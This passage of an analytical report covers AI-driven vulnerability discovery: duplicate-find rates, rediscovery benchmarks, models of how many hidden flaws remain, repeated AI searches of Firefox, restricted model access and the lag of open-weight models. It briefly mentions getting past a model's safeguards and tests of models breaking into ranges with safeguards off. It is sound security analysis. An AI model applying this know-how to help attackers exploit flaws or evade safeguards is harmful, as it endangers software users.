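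Neither developer gave a collision rate, however. A list that receives 50 reports a week could see a duplicate every day whether the rate was 15% or much higher. Some duplicates also shouldn't count as collisions here, because defenders had already fixed the flaw. Torvalds complained that people spent their time replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier, and in those cases the second person had been searching an old copy of the code. The kernel is also among the most closely examined programs in the world, so other software will probably have fewer collisions.

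Some people who report AI findings have seen few duplicates. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, ROI AI (2026) wrote that it had sent a dozen or so flaws to one major project and that none had yet been called a duplicate. Earlier in the discussion, Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, had described being tempted to assume that anything found with an LLM is trivial for others to find. ROI AI's experience doesn't settle much, because with a collision rate of 10%, similar to Chrome's before AI, a dozen reports would contain no duplicates 28% of the time. With a rate of 50% that would almost never happen, so a rate that high is very unlikely for that one project.

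Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software gives a duplicate rate that is hard to interpret. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of 37,966 findings (4.4%) as duplicates by 2 November 2026, though a table in the same article gives 1,670. The number had been two on 8 September.

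VulnCheck attributes the jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, to delay, because the longer a flaw waits for a fix, the more likely someone else is to find it. Delay is probably part of the explanation, but an increase this large and fast looks more like a change in how Anthropic keeps its records, or a batch of old cases entered at once. Some of the duplicates may also be Anthropic's own scans reporting one flaw twice, a mistake Herr and colleagues had to correct in their Chrome data.

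The share of duplicates also depends on the total used. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of its findings public. If it marks duplicates only among those, the share is 22.5%, about the same as for Android before AI. The ledger is therefore consistent with a rate no higher than human searchers had, or with one several times as high as RAND's.

### Tests of rediscovery

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, because the experimenters know which flaws are there. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 flaws in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. The flaws had already been found by an AI system belonging to AISLE, the security company the researchers work for. They gave ten small, cheap models the vulnerable version of each project and told them which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code, but not what was wrong. Another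 AI model judged the answers, giving credit only for those that identified the same code, cause, method of attack and consequences as the original finding.

The best-performing model found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four attempts. Five others found at least 50. None was among the most capable models of its time, and some were open-weight, so an attacker wouldn't need the best AI to find many of the flaws that a commercial scanner finds.

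Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one, and about 62% of the successes were flaws that a model found in some of its four attempts but missed in others. Mixing models was a better use of money, since twelve attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best single model found 65 for $128. Two searchers with different models therefore overlap less than two with the same model, and a defender who uses only one tool leaves more flaws for attackers who use other tools.

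The kind of code mattered even more. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects, 63% in PHP projects and 31% in projects written in C, the language of most operating systems and much basic internet software. With a short briefing on the code, all ten models found 21 of the flaws and none found 11 others, nine of which were in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in web applications the mistake is usually visible in the files the model is reading, whereas a flaw in C often depends on interactions among many separate parts of a program.

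A smaller test produced much lower rates. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, took six flaws in C code that they could link to Claude Mythos Preview, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. For each flaw, they gave each of three models the right file and three attempts. GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, in 5 of its 18 attempts. The model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. None of them found the OpenBSD flaw. Models most often failed because they settled early on another plausible mistake in the same file and stopped looking.

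These results probably understate how often attackers could repeat Mythos Preview's finds. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, whereas Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times. If a flaw turns up in one run out of a hundred, nine attempts will all miss it 91% of the time. The result reported for "Claude Opus 4.7" may also belong to a much older and weaker model, because the methods section gives the identifier of a model dated May 2025.

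Both tests made the job easier by telling the models where to look, whereas an attacker starting from nothing has to find the right file among thousands. Some of the flaws had also been public for months and may have been in the models' training data. The 68% is therefore closer to an upper limit for small models than to the rate to expect in practice. AISLE also chose the flaws from its own successes, so they may be unusually easy for AI to find.

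Together, the tests suggest that the collision rate depends heavily on who has the better tool. Suppose a strong model finds 500 flaws and a weaker one finds 200, all of them among the 500. If defenders have the strong model and attackers the weak one, attackers have no flaws that the defenders missed. If attackers have the strong model, they have 300. The collision rate is 100% of the weaker model's finds and 40% of the stronger model's.

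### The same tools, or different places to look

The 1,000-flaw model assumed that the two searches were independent, but the outcome depends as much on where each side looks as on how good it is at finding flaws. If each side finds 500 flaws, attackers keep 250 when the searches are independent, none when both sides find the same 500, and all 500 when the two sides find no flaws in common.

In 2005, Ozment listed several reasons why searchers find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and they concentrate on the small part of a program that handles security. When someone describes a new type of flaw or target, many others look for it at once. Between August and October 2004, for example, 22 flaws came to light in graphics libraries, the code that programs use to open image files. Herr and colleagues add that searchers follow one another's published work. Anyone who saw two well-known Google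 researchers repeatedly finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner in 2017 could guess that it contained more.

LLM tools combine these causes because they gave many people a similar new technique at the same time. If Ozment's explanation is right, collisions should be unusually frequent just after each new model comes out, then become rarer as the obvious flaws run out.

The two sides also find more of the same flaws when some flaws are easier to find than others, even if they don't share a tool. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 flaws are easy and each side finds 90% of them, while the other 500 are hard and each side finds 10%. Each side still finds 500 in all, but they now have 410 in common, which leaves attackers only 90 that defenders haven't found. In HoF-Bench, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found another 11, which looks more like this mix than like a set of equally difficult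 flaws.

However, attackers don't have to search like defenders. They can run the defenders' tools first, discard whatever those tools report, and spend the rest of their budget looking for flaws the tools miss. They can also choose software that no defender is examining, such as programs a company wrote for its own use, or devices whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Suppose 1,000 flaws are spread evenly through the code, defenders search only half of it, and each side finds 95% of the flaws wherever it searches. Attackers then keep 24 flaws in the half that defenders search and 475 in the other half. The total, 499, is the same as if defenders searched everything but fixed only half of what they found.

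BUSBY's record suggests that skilled attackers were able to find flaws that others mostly missed, whether or not they meant to. Its researchers looked for flaws that customers could use, and only about one in 17 became public in a typical year. Ablon and Bogart point out that teams using the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. That may be happening now to attackers who rely on widely available models, but there is no public record like BUSBY's from the AI period to confirm it.

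The evidence suggests that collisions have become common in a few famous open-source projects and among people who use the same popular tools. Attackers who rely on those tools to attack those projects will lose their advantage sooner than they used to. There is much less reason to expect collisions in software that few people scan, where a flaw an attacker finds may stay private about as long as it did before.

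### Estimating the total from the overlap

Collisions can also help to answer how many flaws a program contains. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 100 and find that ten have marks. If marked fish make up a tenth of the second catch, the first 100 were probably about a tenth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. For software the formula is

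estimated total flaws = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) ÷ flaws found by both

If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and ten are the same, they would estimate that it has 1,000 flaws, of which they have found 190. Herr and colleagues suggest that, with more work, rediscovery rates could improve estimates of the density of flaws in software.

The method relies on the two searchers working independently and on all flaws being equally easy to find. If some flaws are easier, both searchers tend to find those, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. In the example above with 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, each searcher finds 500 and they share 410, so the formula gives 610 flaws instead of 1,000.

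HoF-Bench shows how large this error can be, because its total number of flaws is known. The average model found about 34 of the 95 flaws in one attempt. If two attempts had been independent, they would have shared about 12 flaws. The published averages imply that two attempts by the same model shared 24 to 26. With 34, 34 and 25, the formula estimates a total of 46 flaws, less than half the real number. Two people running the same tool on the same program would make the same mistake and might conclude that they had found most of the flaws. Using two different models should reduce the error but not remove it, because the calculation leaves out flaws that nobody's methods can find. In HoF-Bench, ten of the 95 flaws went unfound in every attempt by every model.

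Other circumstances push the estimate too high. If the teams search different parts of a program, their findings will overlap little even if few flaws remain. Fixing flaws has a similar effect, because a second team can't find a flaw that developers have already removed. Two teams that scan the same version of the same code at the same time avoid both problems, and can treat their estimate as a minimum.

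## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

An estimate of how many flaws a program contains soon goes out of date because programmers keep adding new ones. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if the number of undiscovered flaws falls and stays low. Researchers have disagreed since 2004 about whether searching for flaws has that effect.

### The stock equation

The stock grows when programmers make mistakes and shrinks when someone finds them:

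dU/dt = n − hU

U is the number of undiscovered flaws in a piece of software, and dU/dt is the speed at which that number changes. Programmers add n new flaws a year. The yearly chance that someone finds any particular hidden flaw is h, which equals 1/T in the exponential model of how long flaws stay hidden. If flaws stay hidden for four years on average, h is 0.25. (Strictly, h is a rate and can be more than 1.)

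The stock stops changing when searchers find flaws as fast as programmers write them, which happens at U = n/h. With n = 100 and h = 0.25, the steady stock is 400. If cheap discovery raises h to 2.5, the steady stock is 40, and most of the fall comes within a year:

| | Hidden flaws at end of year | Flaws found during year |
|---|---|---|
| Before cheap discovery | 400 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 70 | 430 |
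| Year 2 | 42 | 127 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 102 |

Searchers find 100 flaws a year at the start and about 100 a year at the end, because in the long run they can't find flaws faster than programmers write them. Cheap discovery causes a temporary surge, after which developers have about as many flaws to fix each year as before, but far fewer remain undiscovered.

The result changes if AI also makes code much easier to write. Suppose n rises tenfold as well, to 1,000 new flaws a year. The steady stock is then 1,000/2.5, or 400, which is its original level. Searchers now find 1,000 flaws a year, so developers have ten times as many patches to write, and attackers have ten times as many chances to find a flaw first. The stock shrinks only if h rises by a larger factor than n.

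The equation also treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Suppose that, besides the 400, the software contains another 400 flaws that no current tool can find. A better model that could find this second layer would cause a second surge of nearly 370 extra finds within a year, and a third layer, still harder to find, would cause a third surge. If each layer is half the size of the one before, the surges die away, but if the layers don't shrink, the supply won't run out on any timescale that matters to defenders.

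### The dispute over old code

Researchers can test whether searching uses up flaws by following one fixed version of a program. Nobody adds flaws to a version that has already shipped, so n is zero and the number found each year should decline steadily. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for that decline in 1,391 flaws from a US government database, dating each flaw by the release of the earliest version it affected.

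Rescorla examined four products separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws did produce a decline, but Rescorla warned that pooling exaggerates it, because programs released during the study can't yet have old flaws. Even so, the pooled curve gives h of only about 0.25 a year. (The paper puts the half-life of a flaw at 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another. The fitted curve implies 2.8.)

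His case against reporting flaws, which Ozment disputed, rests on this result. Reporting a flaw leads to some attacks on people who don't install the patch, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p, and then the cost is C_pub plus C_priv, the damage done while only attackers know of it. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

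p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attackers do a fifth as much damage while a flaw is secret as they do once it is public, reporting the flaw does more good than harm only if the chance that someone else would have found it is above 83%. If finding flaws doesn't deplete the supply, that chance is close to zero and reporting does more harm than good. Rescorla suggested moving some of the effort from finding flaws to patching them faster.

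His data were too weak to prove that the stock of flaws wasn't shrinking. The FreeBSD sample had only 39 flaws. The fitted trend sloped downward for three of the four products, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish a slow decline from none.

Ozment, who had studied duplicate finds, returned to the question with better data. In the 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, he and Schechter traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD through the source code to the release that introduced them. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had worked hard on security, so if even that project showed no depletion, others presumably wouldn't either.

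Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter tested seven models of how the rate of discovery falls over time, and only one both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the version 2.3 flaws, leaving about 42, and the expected rate of reports fell from nineteen a year to about nine by the end of the study.

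The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws, and 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since version 2.3. A program's security can therefore depend for many years on code that nobody is rewriting.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to cover 1998 to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. Their OpenBSD count averages about 20 flaws a year up to late 2005 and eight a year after that. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both programs, although the figures for the newest releases are too low because people have had less time to find their flaws.

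The decline in OpenSBD is good evidence of depletion only if people kept searching as hard as before, and none of the three studies could measure effort. Few known flaws may mean only that few people were looking. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, the encryption library, by the end of 2016, after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 had drawn attention to it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes may partly reflect staffing.

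Changes in how hard people searched for flaws could bias the results either way. Growing interest in Windows could have hidden real depletion in Rescorla's data, and waning interest in OpenBSD could have made its flaws seem to be running out when they weren't. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no consistent rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, though some projects had strong trends.

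In 2026, Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD, including the 27-year-old one, after two decades in which reports had slowed. Earlier searchers had probably found much of what their methods could reach, as Ozment and Schechter believed, but other flaws stayed out of reach. Their 67.6% is best understood as a share of the flaws that people could find with the methods of 1998 to 2005. Any estimate of how much AI has found so far should likewise be understood as a share of what current methods can find.

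### Whether AI has already found most of them

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on AI and hacking, Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, earlier models and fuzzing (where people had used it) together found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. If so, 25 to 43 severe flaws remain for every 100 found so far, and no later model could find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did.

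Chauvin gives two main reasons. Nobody had ever searched most of that code for vulnerabilities, so the model found many in large part because it was the first to look. Severe flaws also tend to be easy to spot for someone who is looking for them and happens to read the right code. Chauvin lists exceptions, mainly race conditions, weaknesses in encryption protocols, and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

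Chauvin also calls the opposite view reasonable, that each generation of models will find more elaborate flaws than the last and that many will remain after the first large haul. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's technology chief for Firefox, rejects a strong version of this view. Holley said Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and doubted that future models would discover entirely new kinds, SecurityWeek reported. Holley also said that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

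A finite number of flaws can still be very large, though, and experts may never have had time to look for some of the flaws they could have found. The important question is whether later searches of the same code find fewer flaws.

### Repeated searches of Firefox

Firefox provides the best test, because several strong models searched it within one year and Mozilla rated the severity of what they found.

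| Model | Reported in 2026 | High-severity flaws found | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 14 | two weeks of searching by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 180 | Mozilla's own search, fixes in a single release |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 81 | after months of further AI searches by Mozilla |

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first search, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Of these, 14 were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies that Mozilla fixed around 75 that year.

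Mozilla then built its own system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Many copies of an AI model work in parallel. Each is told that a particular file contains a bug and asked to find it and write a test that triggers it. Running the test weeds out false alarms. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

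The jump from 14 to 180 doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because Mozilla had also improved its system and searched far more of the code. Mozilla reported finding "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in the same system, so part of the April surge came from searching properly for the first time, as Chauvin's argument implies.

By the third search, the most obvious flaws should already have been gone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work, still found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought.

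Chauvin's guess implies that 45 to 77 high-severity flaws remained in Firefox after Mythos Preview found 180. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber alone found 81. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high. Some or all of the 81 are probably among them, since Mozilla credited OpenAI in the release's security notice. That one release fixed more high-severity flaws than Chauvin's guess implies were left in the whole browser.

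New code explains some of the excess. If programmers add high-severity flaws to Firefox about as fast as Mozilla fixed them in 2025, they added nearly 40 between April and October. Subtracting those from the 108 leaves about 70, near the top of Chauvin's range, before counting the flaws that Mozilla fixed from May to September. Chauvin's guess also covers only code that the model reviewed, and Mythos Preview may not have reviewed all of Firefox by April. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not found all the hidden bugs and was still directing its searches at particular areas of the code.

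The guess therefore looks somewhat too high for Firefox, but hauls have shrunk so far, as predicted. GPT-6 Cyber's haul was 45% the size of Mythos Preview's. If each later haul were again 45% of the one before, Mythos Preview would have found about 55% of the high-severity flaws this whole line of models could find. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two searches, which had different budgets. GPT-6 Cyber also comes from a different company, and in the HoF-Bench tests a mixture of models found more flaws than repeated attempts by the best one. Mythos Preview may therefore have missed some of the 81 because of its particular blind spots, and another model of equal strength might have found them.

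The kinds of flaw found in Firefox also count against the idea that severe flaws are mostly simple. In a small sample that Mozilla published, one 15-year-old bug depended on unusual conditions occurring together in distant parts of the browser. A 20-year-old bug was a use-after-free error, and two others needed precisely timed race conditions. The sample is skewed towards interesting cases, but AI does find flaws of the types that Chauvin listed as exceptions, and those types are the most likely to make up a deeper layer.

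Public counts of Firefox's flaws need careful reading as a measure of the trend. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs found by its own staff and tools under three CVE numbers. It now publishes a separate notice for each bug, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so the number of CVE records would rise hugely even if the number of bugs stayed the same. Mozilla has also released new versions of Firefox more often since September, so each release covers less time. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 flaws in Mozilla's list at the end of September. The rise to 167 four weeks later is about as large as OpenAI's batch, which suggests that a new model's arrival caused most of it.

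The most comparable figures for the Linux kernel measure how many flaws a model can turn into working attacks. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written 166 working exploits with the same set-up. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to the kernel's developers. The number of flaws a capable attacker could use rose almost sixfold between the two models without anyone adding flaws to the kernel. A better model can make more of the latent flaws dangerous even as their total number shrinks, because flaws that looked harmless or too awkward to exploit become usable.

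### Flaws in new code

In the long run the stock depends on n as much as on h, and the older studies found little progress in reducing n. Ozment and Schechter counted the reported flaws per million lines of new code in each OpenBSD release and found 33 for version 2.4, none for version 2.8 and 8.6 for the original code. They suspected that the high figure for 2.4 reflected new security features, which attract both mistakes and scrutiny. Shi and colleagues found the same erratic pattern over 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both programs became safer because developers kept repairing code from earlier versions, but new code was not reliably better than before.

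AI could change this by checking code before release, when there is no patch for users to install or attackers to study. Mozilla planned in May to have its system examine each change as programmers submit it, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. Chauvin expects new code to ship largely free of vulnerabilities once such checks are normal.

A check that catches a share s of new flaws cuts the inflow in the stock equation from n to n × (1 − s). If AI-written code raises n from 100 to 1,000, a check that catches 90% brings the inflow back to 100, and with h = 2.5 the stock settles at 40. A check that catches half leaves an inflow of 500 and a stock of 200. The flaws that get through are the hardest for defenders' tools to find, so h will be lower for them and the true stock will be larger than these figures.

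Developers can also prevent whole types of flaw. Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, by tampering with a shared part of the browser's internal code. It locked that part by default instead of fixing the flaws one at a time. Mozilla later found many attempts to use the same method in the logs of its AI searches, all blocked by the change.

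Memory-safe languages such as Rust do this on a larger scale. They rule out most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, the most common type of serious flaw in C and C++. Google moved most new Android code to such languages and largely left the old code in place. It reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The yearly number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, before AI searching became cheap. The stock equation predicts such a fall when n drops and people keep finding old flaws at the usual rate. If programmers had added no new memory errors, a fall that fast would imply h of about 0.32 a year, close to the 0.25 from Rescorla's pooled data.

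Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission to see a file. These errors are common in web applications, where the small models in HoF-Bench did best, and attackers can easily find them with cheap AI tools.

AI-written code seems to have a high rate of flaws, at least when written by the models of 2025. The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models did no better. But Veracode chose tasks that a careless programmer would likely get wrong, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower. The test also had no human programmers for comparison, and one-off answers to short requests differ from code that an AI agent has tested and a colleague has reviewed.

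A flaw rate per task also isn't enough to calculate n, which depends on how much code people release. If AI-written code has as many flaws per line as human code, but programmers release three times as much code, n triples. The tenfold rise in the example above is invented, but n could rise a lot without any fall in code quality. A large rise would do the most harm in small companies and in-house software, where programmers can use AI to write code without using it to search for flaws before release.

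## How long defenders have the better tools first

In the 1,000-flaw model, attackers and defenders get equally good tools at the same time. A company that builds a strong discovery model can give defenders a head start by letting only them use it at first. Defenders can then find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get an equally good model, which leaves attackers fewer usable flaws to find.

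A long head start helps defenders little if they repair slowly. Suppose a sector's software contains 1,000 hidden flaws and the new model raises the yearly discovery rate h to 2.5, as in the earlier example. If defenders alone have the model for six months, they find 1 − exp(−2.5 × 0.5), or 71%, of the flaws. If they have fixed all of these on every machine by the time attackers get the model, attackers can find only the other 287. If they have fixed only half, attackers can find 643.

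### Restricted access in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the aim was to give their defenders "a head start".

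Anthropic said in May that it had not released the model to everyone because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later, on 9 June according to the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but it passed high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Glasswing members therefore had exclusive use of this class of model for nine weeks, and of models without the safeguards for longer.

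Anthropic later split the programme into three access tiers that security teams apply for. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 as of September, which would have left European defenders without the unrestricted version.

OpenAI also restricted its specialised models. According to CERT-EU, GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for defensive work such as analysing programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to verified defenders and teams that protect critical software. Later in the year, it gave GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, only to approved defenders.

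### The lag of open-weight models

Restricting access to one company's model protects defenders only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most predictable source. Once such a model is released, attackers can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at attacking computer systems. It used short tests of single skills and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In July 2026 it found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models were much cheaper to run.

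Other measurements give similar figures. In December 2025, AISI used other people's data to estimate the lag in general ability at four to eight months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's restricted model from June.

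| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, general ability | best available in late 2025 | earlier frontier models | 4–8 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | earlier frontier models | 6–7 months |
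| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

These results imply that the Glasswing head start over people using open-weight models lasted between about three and seven months. In July, the best open-weight model that AISI tested matched only closed models from before Mythos Preview. By November, people could download an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview's successor.

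That range was close to the best public forecast. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April, that pointed to open models catching up between September and November. Other warnings were vaguer. Also in June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". An open letter with more than 100 signatories also warned that defenders had little time (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

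A lag in months doesn't show how much better the defenders' tools are. For that, AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's estimate from February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate a lag of L months means that the better model can handle tasks

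2^(L/4.7)

times as long. A four-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a seven-month lag a factor of 2.8. The true factor for Mythos Preview was probably larger, because it beat the trend.

However, these tests mostly measure breaking into networks, and the lag in finding flaws may be shorter. In HoF-Bench, small, cheap models that were told which files to read found up to 68% of the flaws a commercial system had found. A head start probably matters most for flaws that only the best models can find or exploit.

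Attackers may not need to wait for open-weight models either. AISI saw similar jumps in ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, but Anthropic could restrict only its own model. An attacker with access to GPT-5.5 and a way past its safeguards would have had a strong tool within weeks of Glasswing's launch.

Each stronger model can give defenders a new head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will reach that level in the first half of 2027.

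### How long a lab should wait

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how long a lab should keep a new model from attackers. In the game, the lab can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to a defender W weeks before an attacker gets it. The defender and the attacker then respond.

The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one to three flaws, and each can attempt one step on one flaw per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model, except that releasing a tested patch always works. After release, another 11% of machines install the patch each week, so all of them have it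 after about nine weeks. When the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage that week is

damage = d × (1 − share of machines patched)

where d is the damage when no machine has the patch. The lab's payoff is the defender's result minus a fixed cost for each week it keeps the model from the attacker.

If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. With the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues used for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the average times for a single flaw are:

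| Who has which model | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half, so the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. The attacker gains more because it has fewer steps and because the new model improved most at writing exploits. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit. The attacker can still do damage after that because the patch takes nine more weeks to reach every machine.

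The full game gives the same result. As both players move up through five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises by about a quarter and the defender's losses hardly change. Withholding the model from both sides also doesn't help, because neither gains an advantage over the other. With two flaws, the lab's best choice is to give the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker. Compared with an immediate public release, this cuts the defender's losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

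The 168 days are weak evidence of how long a head start should last, and they are not a forecast of how long one will last. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 84 days. The result also depends on the cost of delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had no data. They tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best answer was neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay. As the cost rises, the best head start gets shorter and eventually disappears.

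The probabilities are also estimates, which Landolt and colleagues got by asking five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, to derive them from benchmark results. When they varied the probabilities at random within the simulated experts' range of disagreement, giving defenders some head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95% of cases. The case for a head start is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular length.

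The game also leaves out competition between labs, which could defeat the strategy. Its attacker stays one generation behind until the lab releases the new model, whereas a real attacker can download an open-weight model or use another company's. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the last seven weeks of a 24-week head start would not protect defenders. The lab in the game also counts all of the defender's losses as its own, so a real company that cared less about them would release sooner.

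Other assumptions in the game favour the defender. The defender can see how far the attacker has got, and every machine eventually gets the patch. The game also has at most three flaws, while Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

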